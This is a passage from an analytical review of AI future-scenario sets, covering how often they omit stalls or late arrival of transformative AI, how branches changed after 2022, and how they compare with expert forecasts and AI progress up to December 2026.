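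Slowdown is a better code than stall for the second ending, Decentralised Mayhem, because progress picks up before cyberattacks curtail it. The think tank even expects training runs to grow faster than their trend in 2029, as developers rush to build closed models that can defend against the attacks. However, the same notes describe the whole Plateau as "stagnant" compared with the Big AI scenario, which could make this ending a stall too. Recoding it would add a stall to the count of scenarios, but not to the count of sets, since the set already has one.

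Two scenarios counted as slowdowns might be strict stalls. The UK's AI Disappoints scenario comes close to one, and Anthropic's modest scenario is compatible with existing models spreading to more tasks without getting better.

| Change to the table | Sets with no strict stall |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| AI-Fizzle becomes a slowdown | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| A Bright Winter does too | 18 of 21 (86%) |
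| The Precision Economy does too | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Instead, AI Disappoints and Anthropic's modest scenario become strict stalls | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Only the newest set from each author counts | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Five sets with the weakest link to AI timelines drop out | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Five single storylines come in | 21 of 26 (81%) |

The five sets with the weakest link to timelines are from PwC, Makridakis, Shell, Policy Horizons Canada, and ARL and CNI. PwC keeps the speed of AI the same in all its scenarios, Makridakis sorts opinions, Shell's scenarios are about energy, and the other two sets mostly vary how people design, use or govern AI. Without these five, the share of sets that leave out a stall or a future without transformative AI falls by seven percentage points.

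The five storylines are Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and three works by other authors: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. *AI 2027* gives those three as examples of alternative scenarios good enough to earn a $2,500 payment. Assuming that none of the three depicts a stall and that all three reach transformative AI, adding the five storylines raises the number of sets and storylines without a branch where transformative AI fails to arrive from 3 of 20 to 7 of 25 (28%).

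That increase comes mostly from how omissions are counted. A single storyline has one branch, so every story with a fast timeline counts as leaving out a future without transformative AI, however seriously its author takes that possibility. Storylines would be more useful in a count of which futures get attention.

Under all these changes, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the sets lack a strict stall. The share of scenarios that are strict stalls ranges from 2% if only the OECD's and the Canadian workshop's count, to 9% if every doubtful case does. Recoding has less effect on the share of sets that lack a no-arrival branch, because most sets have at least two such scenarios. That share would rise to 4 of 21 (19%) if the health department's adaptation counted as a separate set.

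None of these tests shows how often two people would code the same scenario the same way, and nobody has measured this for timeline branches. Coders would probably disagree most about whether a scenario is a slowdown or a strict stall.

### What earlier reviews counted

Earlier reviews of scenarios don't provide a comparable omission rate because they sorted methods, purposes or assumptions instead of arrival times. The closest precedent, *How digital will the future be?* (Bugeau and Ligozat, 2023), examined 35 scenarios from 14 foresight studies to see what role digital technology plays in futures shaped by climate change. All 35 scenarios included digital technology, but none of the studies covering society as a whole imagined a breakthrough in the technologies already in use.

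No study in their sample, therefore, included a future without digital technology. This is more striking because they had not selected studies for mentioning digital technology. But like the AI table, their sample depended on what could be found. They started with studies they already knew, searched online for more, and acknowledged a bias towards wealthy countries, with many studies from France.

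Bugeau and Ligozat also read scenarios more strictly, recording a technology only if the text named it, even when an application such as precision farming clearly implied it. Applying that rule here would change many no-arrival codes to question marks, because scenarios about work and daily life rarely state that AI falls short of doing most cognitive work. It would probably affect strict stalls less, since an author who builds a story around a stall usually mentions it.

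For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched more systematically, using fixed search terms on ten years of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library. They found 555 records. Two of them screened abstracts separately until their agreement reached 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. One author then screened the remaining 355. They kept 59 records, of which 21 were mainly about AI.

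The reviewers agreed closely on which papers to include, which is easier to judge than whether AI has stalled or only slowed. They coded why researchers used scenarios and how far the public took part, but not when transformative AI arrives in them. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value. Most of these scenarios were about particular technologies, such as voice assistants for older people, so a date for transformative AI would have had little relevance.

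A search limited to academic databases would also miss most of the sets in the table, which appeared as reports or on websites. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed how 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI treated time, probability and plausibility. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of technology companies. They chose peer-reviewed work for its presumed rigour, but noted that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their review therefore provides little evidence about the scenarios that policymakers use.

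Other surveys, including Avin's, cover methods or forecasts. Convergence Analysis compared predictions of when transformative AI will arrive and, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, reviewed planning methods that might help where forecasts are unreliable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, called for the "most likely" scenarios for transformative AI and noted that little work mapping the technology's possible paths was publicly known. Researchers who took that request literally would have had no reason to write about a stall they thought unlikely.

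The most recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discusses a stall but does not develop it as a scenario in detail. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the research organisation RAND and did not attempt a systematic review. They largely assumed that investment and improvement would continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They listed several plausible causes of another AI winter, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. They also wrote that lasting stagnation would substantially change the strategic situation, drawing attention away from AGI and towards innovation policy and competitiveness.

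Limiting the scope in this way was reasonable for a review of AGI forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those that lack adequate preparation. They consider stagnation plausible and consequential. They also argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work in easier ones. Whether this makes a separate plan for a stall unnecessary depends on who is planning. Fast progress is probably harder for a team preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but a stall is harder for a government that has borrowed against expected growth from AI.

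## How did the choice of branches change after 2022?

None of the five sets written before the end of 2022 clearly shows transformative AI arriving within 10 years, while 12 of the 16 later sets do. Medium branches became rarer, mostly because the later sets end so soon after they were written. Half of the later sets include a slow future, either a clear slowdown or a strict stall, compared with one of the earlier five.

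The table has no sets from 2020 to 2022, so the change could have begun at any time between 2019 and early 2023. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient dividing line, but the table can't show whether the change began then.

| Measure | Written 2016 to 2019 (5 sets) | Written 2023 to 2026 (16 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the horizon | 16 years | 5 years (15 sets with a horizon) |
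| Clear short branch | 0 (3 unclear) | 12 (3 unclear) |
| Clear medium branch | 2 (2 unclear) | 1 (3 unclear) |
| Clear long branch | 0 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) |
| Clear slowdown or strict stall | 1 | 8 (1 unclear) |
| Strict stall | 1 | 4 |

All 12 sets with a clear short branch are among the 16 later ones. If they were distributed at random among all 21 sets, the chance that none would fall in the earlier five would be about 0.6% (126 of 20,349 arrangements). But three of the earlier sets don't give a clear arrival year. If every unclear set in both periods contained a short branch, the counts would be 3 of 5 earlier sets and 15 of 16 later ones, and a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

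The mix of individual scenarios changed in the same way. None of the 23 scenarios in the earlier sets is clearly a short branch, compared with 24 of the 67 (36%) in the later sets. Medium branches fell from three of 23 to one of 67.

### The slowest scenario

AI in the slowest scenarios became much more capable after 2022, mainly because real AI had improved by the time they were written. The stall scenario that Dellot and colleagues wrote in 2019 and the one the OECD wrote six years later both allow for very little further progress. In the first, developers have given up on fully autonomous vehicles, while in the second, AI completes some software tasks that take an expert hours.

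The slowest branches changed little after 2022, relative to when each set was written. One of five earlier sets includes a strict stall (20%), as do four of 16 later ones (25%). Slowdowns became more common, rising from one set in five to seven in 16, because more sets varied the speed of AI progress. The earlier PwC and Millennium Project sets did not.

The UK's 2026 set is an exception, since even its slowest scenario has AI substantially better than what existed when the set was published. *AI 2027* and the International Monetary Fund's exercise include no slow branch, but neither did the Millennium Project's 2016 set.

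### What shorter horizons removed

The average time between writing and end year fell from 19.0 years to 7.9, a drop of 11.1 years. Later writing dates account for 7.5 years of the drop, as the average year of writing moved from 2017 to 2025. The other 3.6 years come from slightly earlier end years, which averaged about 2033 instead of 2036. Without the Millennium Project's unusually distant end year of 2050, later writing dates account for almost the whole drop.

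Scenario sets mostly kept the same end year as it came closer. PwC wrote about "the future of work in 2030" in 2017, and nine of the 15 later sets with a horizon also end in or around 2030. A medium branch needs at least 11 years, so a set ending in 2030 had room for one in 2017 but no longer did by 2020.

This supports the hypothesis that horizons near 2030 left no room for medium branches. All five earlier sets had room for a medium branch, and two clearly included one. Only four of the later sets had room, counting the undated set from Aaronson and Barak, and one of those four clearly included a medium branch. These numbers are too small to show whether authors with enough room became less interested in medium branches.

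The hypothesis fails for long branches because the earlier sets had no clear ones to remove.

Twelve of the 16 later sets end within 10 years of writing, so they can show only an early arrival or no arrival:

- Eight show both.
- *AI 2027* and the International Monetary Fund's exercise show only early arrivals.
- Deloitte's set shows only no-arrival futures.
- The set from Policy Horizons Canada has three no-arrival scenarios and one that is unclear.

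The remaining four sets are exceptions, but only Korinek's 2023 set is a strong one, because it has AGI arriving after 20 years. Shell's set and Aaronson and Barak's set give no date for transformative AI. The library associations' set covers 11 years, which leaves only one year in which a medium arrival could fall.

Korinek's work shows the effect of the horizon. His 2023 set looked 20 years ahead and included a medium branch. The set he wrote with colleagues for the Anthropic Institute in 2026 looks four years ahead, so it can't include one. The newer set also has different co-authors, a different publisher and a more detailed economic model, so the missing branch may not mean that Korinek changed his mind about a 20-year arrival.

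However, a short horizon can't explain why short branches appeared. Every earlier set looked at least 12 years ahead, so it could have included transformative AI arriving within 10 years. A shorter horizon leaves less time for AI to become transformative, so it should have made such arrivals harder to include.

### McKinsey's date for automating half of all work

Both before and after 2022, the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated when half of today's work activities could be automated. Its scenarios are early and late versions of one forecast, so they don't count as a scenario set here. But they allow a comparison within one institution and, unlike most sets, give dates decades away.

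The consultancy explains the model in McKinsey's *A new future of work* (2024), which covers Europe and the United States. Researchers divide more than 850 occupations into over 2,000 activities and consider 18 technical capabilities for each activity. They then make assumptions about four things:

1. when technology will have the necessary capabilities
2. how long it will take to turn them into working products
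3. when automation will make economic sense
4. how quickly regulators and the public will accept it.

The early scenario uses the most favourable plausible assumption at every step, and the late scenario uses the least favourable. The midpoint is the arithmetic mean of the two, not a separate forecast of the most likely outcome.

The 2017 estimate comes from *A Future That Works*, published that January, and the revision from *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, published in June 2023.

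| Half of work activities automated | Earliest | Midpoint | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of January 2017 | 2035 | 2055 | 2075 |
| Estimate of June 2023 | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |
| Change | 5 years earlier | 10 years earlier | 15 years earlier |
| Wait from 2017 | 18 years | 38 years | 58 years |
| Wait from 2023 | 7 years | 22 years | 37 years |

The midpoint wait fell by 16 years, six from the passage of time and 10 from the revision. The latest date moved most, which narrowed the range from 40 years to 30. If this milestone were the arrival of transformative AI, the midpoint would have moved from a long branch to a medium one and the earliest date from medium to short, while the latest date would still be in a long branch.

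But the milestone measures how much work organisations actually automate, which usually lags behind what technology can do. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American work hours, although adoption "may take decades". Non-physical work makes up 65% of all hours, and software could do about 68% of it (44 of the 65 percentage points). Taken literally, that figure would mean transformative AI had already arrived.

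The McKinsey dates are good evidence that expectations about automation moved, but they don't give an arrival date for transformative AI. The estimate compares technology with the requirements of separate activities, and a machine that can do most activities one at a time may still be unable to do most jobs. It also includes systems shown only in a laboratory and automation that doesn't use AI.

The 2024 study also shows how much generative AI contributed to the forecast. In the midpoint scenario, 30% of American work hours are automated by 2030 if generative AI is included, and 21% if it is not. For 10 European countries, the figures are 27% and 20%. In the model, generative AI therefore accounts for nearly a third of the automation in America and about a quarter in the European countries.

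### Has McKinsey revised its date again?

McKinsey's newer studies, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, do not appear to give a new date for automating half of all work, but the figures in the 2024 study seem to imply one. In that study, the automated share of American work hours rises from 30% in 2030 to 48% in 2035. At that pace it would pass 50% in about 2036, and Europe would follow within a year or so.

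The 2045 date was a worldwide estimate, and rich countries should reach 50% sooner because higher wages give companies there more reason to automate. The nine-year difference is therefore not evidence that the 2045 date moved earlier again. The 2024 study also took its early and late scenarios from the June 2023 work.

The newest study, *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026), is a European counterpart to the American report of the same name. It assumes that 15% to 25% of work hours in the same 10 countries will be automated by 2030. The 25% figure is for the midpoint scenario, and the corresponding figure in 2024 was 27%, so McKinsey's expectation for 2030 hardly changed over two years of rapid AI progress.

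McKinsey estimated in 2023 that existing technology could do 60% to 70% of work globally, and later put the share at 58% for Europe. Johansson and colleagues explain that the 2023 range comes from the early scenario of expert estimates and the 58% from the late one. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that McKinsey became more pessimistic.

McKinsey's main results did shift to nearer dates. The 2017 estimate ran as far as 2075. In 2024 the researchers still drew their curves to 2080 but concentrated on the period to 2030. For 2035 they calculated only adoption rates, not the number of people who would have to change occupation. The main scenarios in the 2025 and 2026 studies end in 2030. The team had a model for later decades, so the lack of a forecast can't explain the nearer focus.

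McKinsey also compared its midpoint scenario with different alternatives for the United States and Europe. The American study from the McKinsey Global Institute used the early scenario, in which the typical skill is almost twice as exposed to automation by 2030. The European study used a slower path, halfway between the midpoint and the late scenario. McKinsey explained in 2024 that the faster path would require Europeans to change occupation much more often than they had before the pandemic. It therefore chose the slower path because of the history of European labour markets, not because of doubts about AI.

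In a box about what could hinder adoption, the 2024 study mentions that technical advances "may stall", for example because of limited energy supplies or slow adoption, but it has no scenario for this. A company that used only the main European results could test slower automation, but not the full late scenario or a technical stall.

### The World Economic Forum in 2018 and 2026

The World Economic Forum is the only body in the table that published one set before 2022 and another after it. Both sets are about jobs in 2030, and half of the scenarios in each involve faster technological change.

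| | 2018 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Time to 2030 | 12 years | 4 years |
| Slower setting | Current pace or slower | Incremental progress |
| Faster setting | Accelerated change | Exponential progress |
| Branches | Six no-arrival, two possible arrivals | Two slowdown, two short |

The current pace of progress seems to have moved from the slower half of the branches to the faster half. In the 2018 set, it was in the slower half, and the faster half required AI progress to speed up. In the 2026 set, exponential progress is close to the existing trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, so the slower half requires progress to fall below that trend. The 2026 set therefore has two slowdown branches, even though it describes more capable AI.

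Workers' skills also have less effect on whether transformative AI arrives. In the 2018 scenarios, it may arrive in two, both of which have people learning slowly. In the 2026 scenarios, exponential progress transforms the economy whether or not workers are ready, and their readiness mainly determines who benefits.

The newer set therefore fits more change into four years than the older one fitted into 12, whereas a closer horizon alone would produce less change. The codes slightly overstate the difference, because the two possible arrivals in the 2018 set would count as short branches if they happened by 2028. But the shift from possible to clear arrivals, with eight fewer years available, still suggests that the Forum expected much faster progress.

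The two sets are not perfectly matched. The 2018 set, which Boston Consulting Group worked on, was meant for governments, businesses, academic institutions and individuals. The 2026 set puts more weight on corporate strategies and investment decisions, where the next few years may matter more.

### Four possible explanations

The first possible explanation, that new kinds of author began to publish, can't account for the whole change. Nine of the 16 later sets come from official bodies or the AI safety field, while none of the five earlier sets does. But these nine are similar to the seven later sets from businesses and other authors. Seven of the nine have a clear short branch (78%), as do five of the other seven (71%), and the median time to the horizon is five years in both groups. The Forum and McKinsey also changed, though neither was a new kind of author. New authors may have mattered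 more for slow futures, since all four of the later strict stalls come from official bodies or the AI safety field.

This comparison could be misleading if the search missed earlier safety work. The table does not include the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest or Tegmark's 2017 book. Kokotajlo's 2021 story covered only the next five years, so at least one safety writer preferred a short horizon before ChatGPT.

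Policy users may also have wanted nearer dates, and this wish was not new in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Preparing the Future Workforce*, part of its 2018 work on jobs, observed that debate often focused on 2030, 2040 or 2050. It considered even 2030 far away and aimed to add an "operational time horizon" closer to the decisions that employers and governments had to make.

The UK Government Office for Science offers some further support. Its handbook generally recommends looking 10 to 20 years ahead, but its AI sets covered only seven and four. Users may have asked for something more immediate, or the office may have thought AI was changing too fast for a longer view. The Forum's pair and McKinsey's studies don't report what users requested, so they can't distinguish between these reasons. Demand for nearer dates would explain the shorter horizons, but not why transformative AI arrives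 before the scenarios end.

The two remaining explanations for the short branches are that AI improved and that forecasts moved earlier. The matched pairs can't fully separate them, because authors who see better AI usually forecast earlier dates. For McKinsey's 2023 revision, for example, researchers reassessed what technology could do after generative AI appeared, and moved their dates for automation up to 15 years earlier.

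Scenario forecasts don't always change when measured AI capabilities do. METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete rose steeply between 2024 and 2026, but McKinsey's European midpoint for 2030 stayed almost the same. McKinsey was forecasting adoption, which also depends on costs, laws and skills, so a forecast of AI's abilities might have changed more. Korinek's fastest scenario even became milder between 2023 and 2026.

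The UK's two sets show that branches kept changing after ChatGPT, since a continued trend led to transformative AI by 2030 in the second set but not in the first. ChatGPT's release in 2022 can't alone explain that later change. Sets from 2020 to 2022 would help show whether short branches had begun to appear before ChatGPT, especially if the same authors published another set soon after its release.

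The effect of the horizon will be easier to test as 2030 becomes too close to be a useful end year. A set written in 2027 with a horizon of 2040 could include an arrival in 2038 or later. If medium branches return in such sets, their absence from 2023 to 2026 was probably due more to the choice of end year than to a belief that AI would arrive soon or not at all.

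## How do the branches compare with expert forecasts and with later progress?

Experts take slow progress and late arrival seriously. In a survey published in March 2026, economists gave slow AI progress up to 2030 an average probability of almost 39%. Forecasts from a panel of AI experts that spring imply a chance of about 60% that AGI won't arrive by 2050, yet none of the 21 scenario sets has a clear long branch. However, by December 2026, AI had passed the level at which it stalls in most of the strict stall scenarios, although a stall could still begin later.

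### A panel with three scenarios of its own

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and scores predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the project will run for three years. The first results came from 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy.

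One question gave panellists three scenarios for the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later reused and summarised these scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks |
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
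| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

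The rapid scenario is a short branch. The moderate scenario is a borderline no-arrival branch, because its AI is an effective collaborator that may or may not be able to do most cognitive work. The slow scenario is a slowdown rather than a strict stall, because AI still improves, but far more slowly than before. If the trend in the OECD's data for 2025 continued, AI would reach eight-hour software tasks in about 13 months, whereas the slow scenario allows more than five years.

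Like most of the other sets, the institute's scenarios therefore include no strict stall. Counting them would bring the sets without one to 17 of 22 (77%).

### The dispute over the 28%

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, leaving 49% for the moderate one. It described slow progress as a plateau close to current levels, with few improvements.

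In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that even the survey's slow scenario assumed either AGI or something close to it. That goes too far, since AI in the slow scenario rarely solves difficult research problems and writes novels that need heavy rewriting. But the critic was right that the scenario doesn't describe a plateau. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until mid-2032. Panellists who expected AI to stop improving had no scenario to choose, and the three on offer may have made fast progress seem normal. The critic would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest improvement.

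One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said panellists had to choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author said more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

That last remark makes the 28% harder to interpret, because people with different expectations could give the same answer. Someone who believes that AI reached the slow scenario in 2025 would choose it if they expected progress to stall completely, while someone who considers household robots a big advance would choose it if they expected five years of steady improvement.

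The critic also objected that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will disappoint. The expert expects 60% of the panel to choose "slow" if it does, and 10% if it doesn't. The expert would then forecast a 30% share for "slow" (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1), despite putting the chance of disappointment at 40%. The two figures are certain to agree only if the whole panel would vote the same way.

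The institute asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and reward the most accurate forecasters. But it accepted that its description was wrong. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid", and it also corrected its announcement. The 28% is also an expected share of votes, and nobody can convert it to a probability without knowing what each expert had in mind.

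### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. This is the better evidence that experts consider slow progress quite likely, but it doesn't isolate a strict stall, because the slow scenario is the same.

The economists also expected fairly mild effects from very capable AI. They forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 under the rapid scenario, compared with 15.4% as early as 2030 in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for Anthropic. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Scenario sets that vary only the speed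 of AI progress therefore miss much of what economists disagree about.

Governments would still have substantial work to do if AI progressed slowly. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly.

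### Five equal parts

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The strict definition required that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperform a professional who ranks above 90% of their peers. It had to do so on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, so the answers are actual probabilities.

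The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each quarter by 80% gives five equal parts:

| When AGI arrives | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% |
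| 2066 to 2099 | 20% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% |

These figures combine the medians of separate answers, so they may not match any one expert's view. A long branch written in 2026 starts in 2052, and the panel's figures imply a nearly 40% probability of arrival between then and the end of the century.

Transformative AI could arrive earlier because it only needs to do most cognitive work. The other half of its definition is an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which is closer to what the panel forecast when asked about AI's overall impact. The experts put the chance of at least that kind of impact by 2040 at 32% in 2025 and 35% in 2026.

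### AI researchers since 2016

Experts gave late arrival even more weight at the time of the earlier scenario sets. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The questions were nearly identical each time, so the answers are comparable (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The dates below are the years by which the researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey.

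| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Wait | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | Long |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | Long |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | Medium |

When the World Economic Forum and Dellot and colleagues wrote about work in 2030 and 2035, AI researchers as a group thought there was an even chance that machines would still fall short in 2060. That forecast fits the many no-arrival branches in early sets, but it doesn't explain why the Millennium Project, the only early team to look more than 25 years ahead, wrote no clear long branch.

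The dates also depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. This surprised them, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The question about tasks told researchers to assume no major disruption to science, so it left out a stall caused by war or economic collapse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that even the single curve for each survey involves judgement, because analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then choose how to combine the curves.

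Superforecasters were even more doubtful. Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk that the institute ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%, and experts put it at 16%.

Forecasts like these can show that a set omits a future many experts expected, as most sets omit late arrival. They can't show that a set should include a strict stall, because neither the panel nor the economists gave one a separate probability. Even a low probability wouldn't by itself justify leaving a stall out, since people hold drills for fires and floods they think unlikely. Experts can also be wrong, as these soon were about the speed of AI progress.

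### AI has passed the strict stalls

A scenario for 2030 can prove wrong well before 2030. If it assumes that the best AI will stay below a certain level of ability, it is wrong once AI exceeds that level, because developers rarely lose an ability they have built.

| Scenario | Written | What the scenario assumes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision Economy | 2019 | Deep learning reaches an impasse early in the 2020s | Overtaken |
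| AI-Fizzle | 2023 | AI stalls fairly soon, with no date | Overtaken if it meant the level of 2023 |
| AI Disappoints (a slowdown) | 2023 | AI struggles with complex reasoning in 2030 | Overtaken |
| Progress Stalls | 2025 | AI in 2030 resembles that of 2025 | Overtaken in software and mathematics |
| AI Stall | 2025 | AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2025 | Overtaken |
| A Bright Winter | 2025 | Progress levels off by late 2026 | It has not levelled off |
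| Slow Burn, Open Frontier (slowdowns) | 2026 | Progress slows after 2028 | Still possible |

METR's February 2026 estimate of 12 hours was well past the four-hour limit in the OECD's stall. METR's stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, rose from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) estimated that this measure was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. If so, AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, whereas AI in the OECD's stall completes four-hour tasks only half the time.

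AI progress in software may soon outpace even the OECD's slowdown scenario. In Progress Slows, AI reaches tasks of about 48 hours in mid-2030, which is two doublings from 12 hours. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, AI would reach 48 hours by about November 2026. At the older rate of seven months, it would take until April 2027, still three years ahead of the scenario.

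The UK's AI Disappoints scenario, in which investors abandon AI in 2025, has not matched events either. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Todd adds that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Government Office for Science itself wrote in 2026 that AI already surpassed experts in some fields.

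In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, both endings start from AI that has stopped improving much by late 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The scenario could still happen a year or two late, but its AI would have to be much better than the useful assistants it originally described.

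Parts of these stall scenarios are still useful for planning. Progress on task length and mathematical proofs is weak evidence about robots, for instance, so a planner could still use the stall in robotics that the OECD describes. A country could also lose access to the best AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. That doesn't count as a stall, because the best AI still existed, but a ministry outside the US could use an old stall scenario to plan for working without it.

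### Forecasters were too slow as well

Many experts also forecast the kind of slow progress described in the slow scenarios. In the panel's first results, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. Only 23% expected a score of at least 90%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

Forecasts of mathematical discovery were further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd, a member of the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

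Some forecasters were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which most participants expected human-level AI by 2040, and half expected it by 2030. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. They were far more optimistic about AI than most experts, which may be why they did better over a year of fast progress, but accuracy over one year doesn't show that they are right about 2030.

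Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most others also expected no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026, and he found none. The business sets' slow futures, in which companies are slow to profit from AI, have therefore matched events better than futures in which the technology stops improving, because they allow for capable AI in an economy that has changed little.

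### *AI 2027* by the same standard

A fair check would include fast scenarios as well as slow ones. The AI Futures Project aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*, so its fast scenario is easier to test than most.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on time. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. Todd, citing the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives 70% to 90%. At 75%, the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026 would have covered 15 months of the story, leaving events about five months behind it.

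Reality is ahead of the story on two other measures. The first is revenue. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The second, which matters most to the plot, is how much AI speeds up its own development. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making its own development 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level the story reaches five months later.

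The 1.7 for November 2026 can't be compared directly with the multiplier of 3 that *AI 2027* has in January 2027. The story's multiplier applies only to algorithms, while the 1.7 is for overall progress, which also depends on computing power. AI has to speed up algorithms by much more than 1.7 times to speed up overall progress by that amount.

The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

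*AI 2027* has therefore held up better over its first 20 months than any of the strict stalls. This doesn't show that the scenario is right, because its biggest predictions, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence that December, were all still in the future at the end of 2026.

### A stall that begins later

Nothing that happened up to December 2026 rules out a stall in 2027 or 2029. Fast progress in one year makes a stall in the next less likely, but the causes described in the scenarios, such as a shortage of data or computing power, could still produce one.

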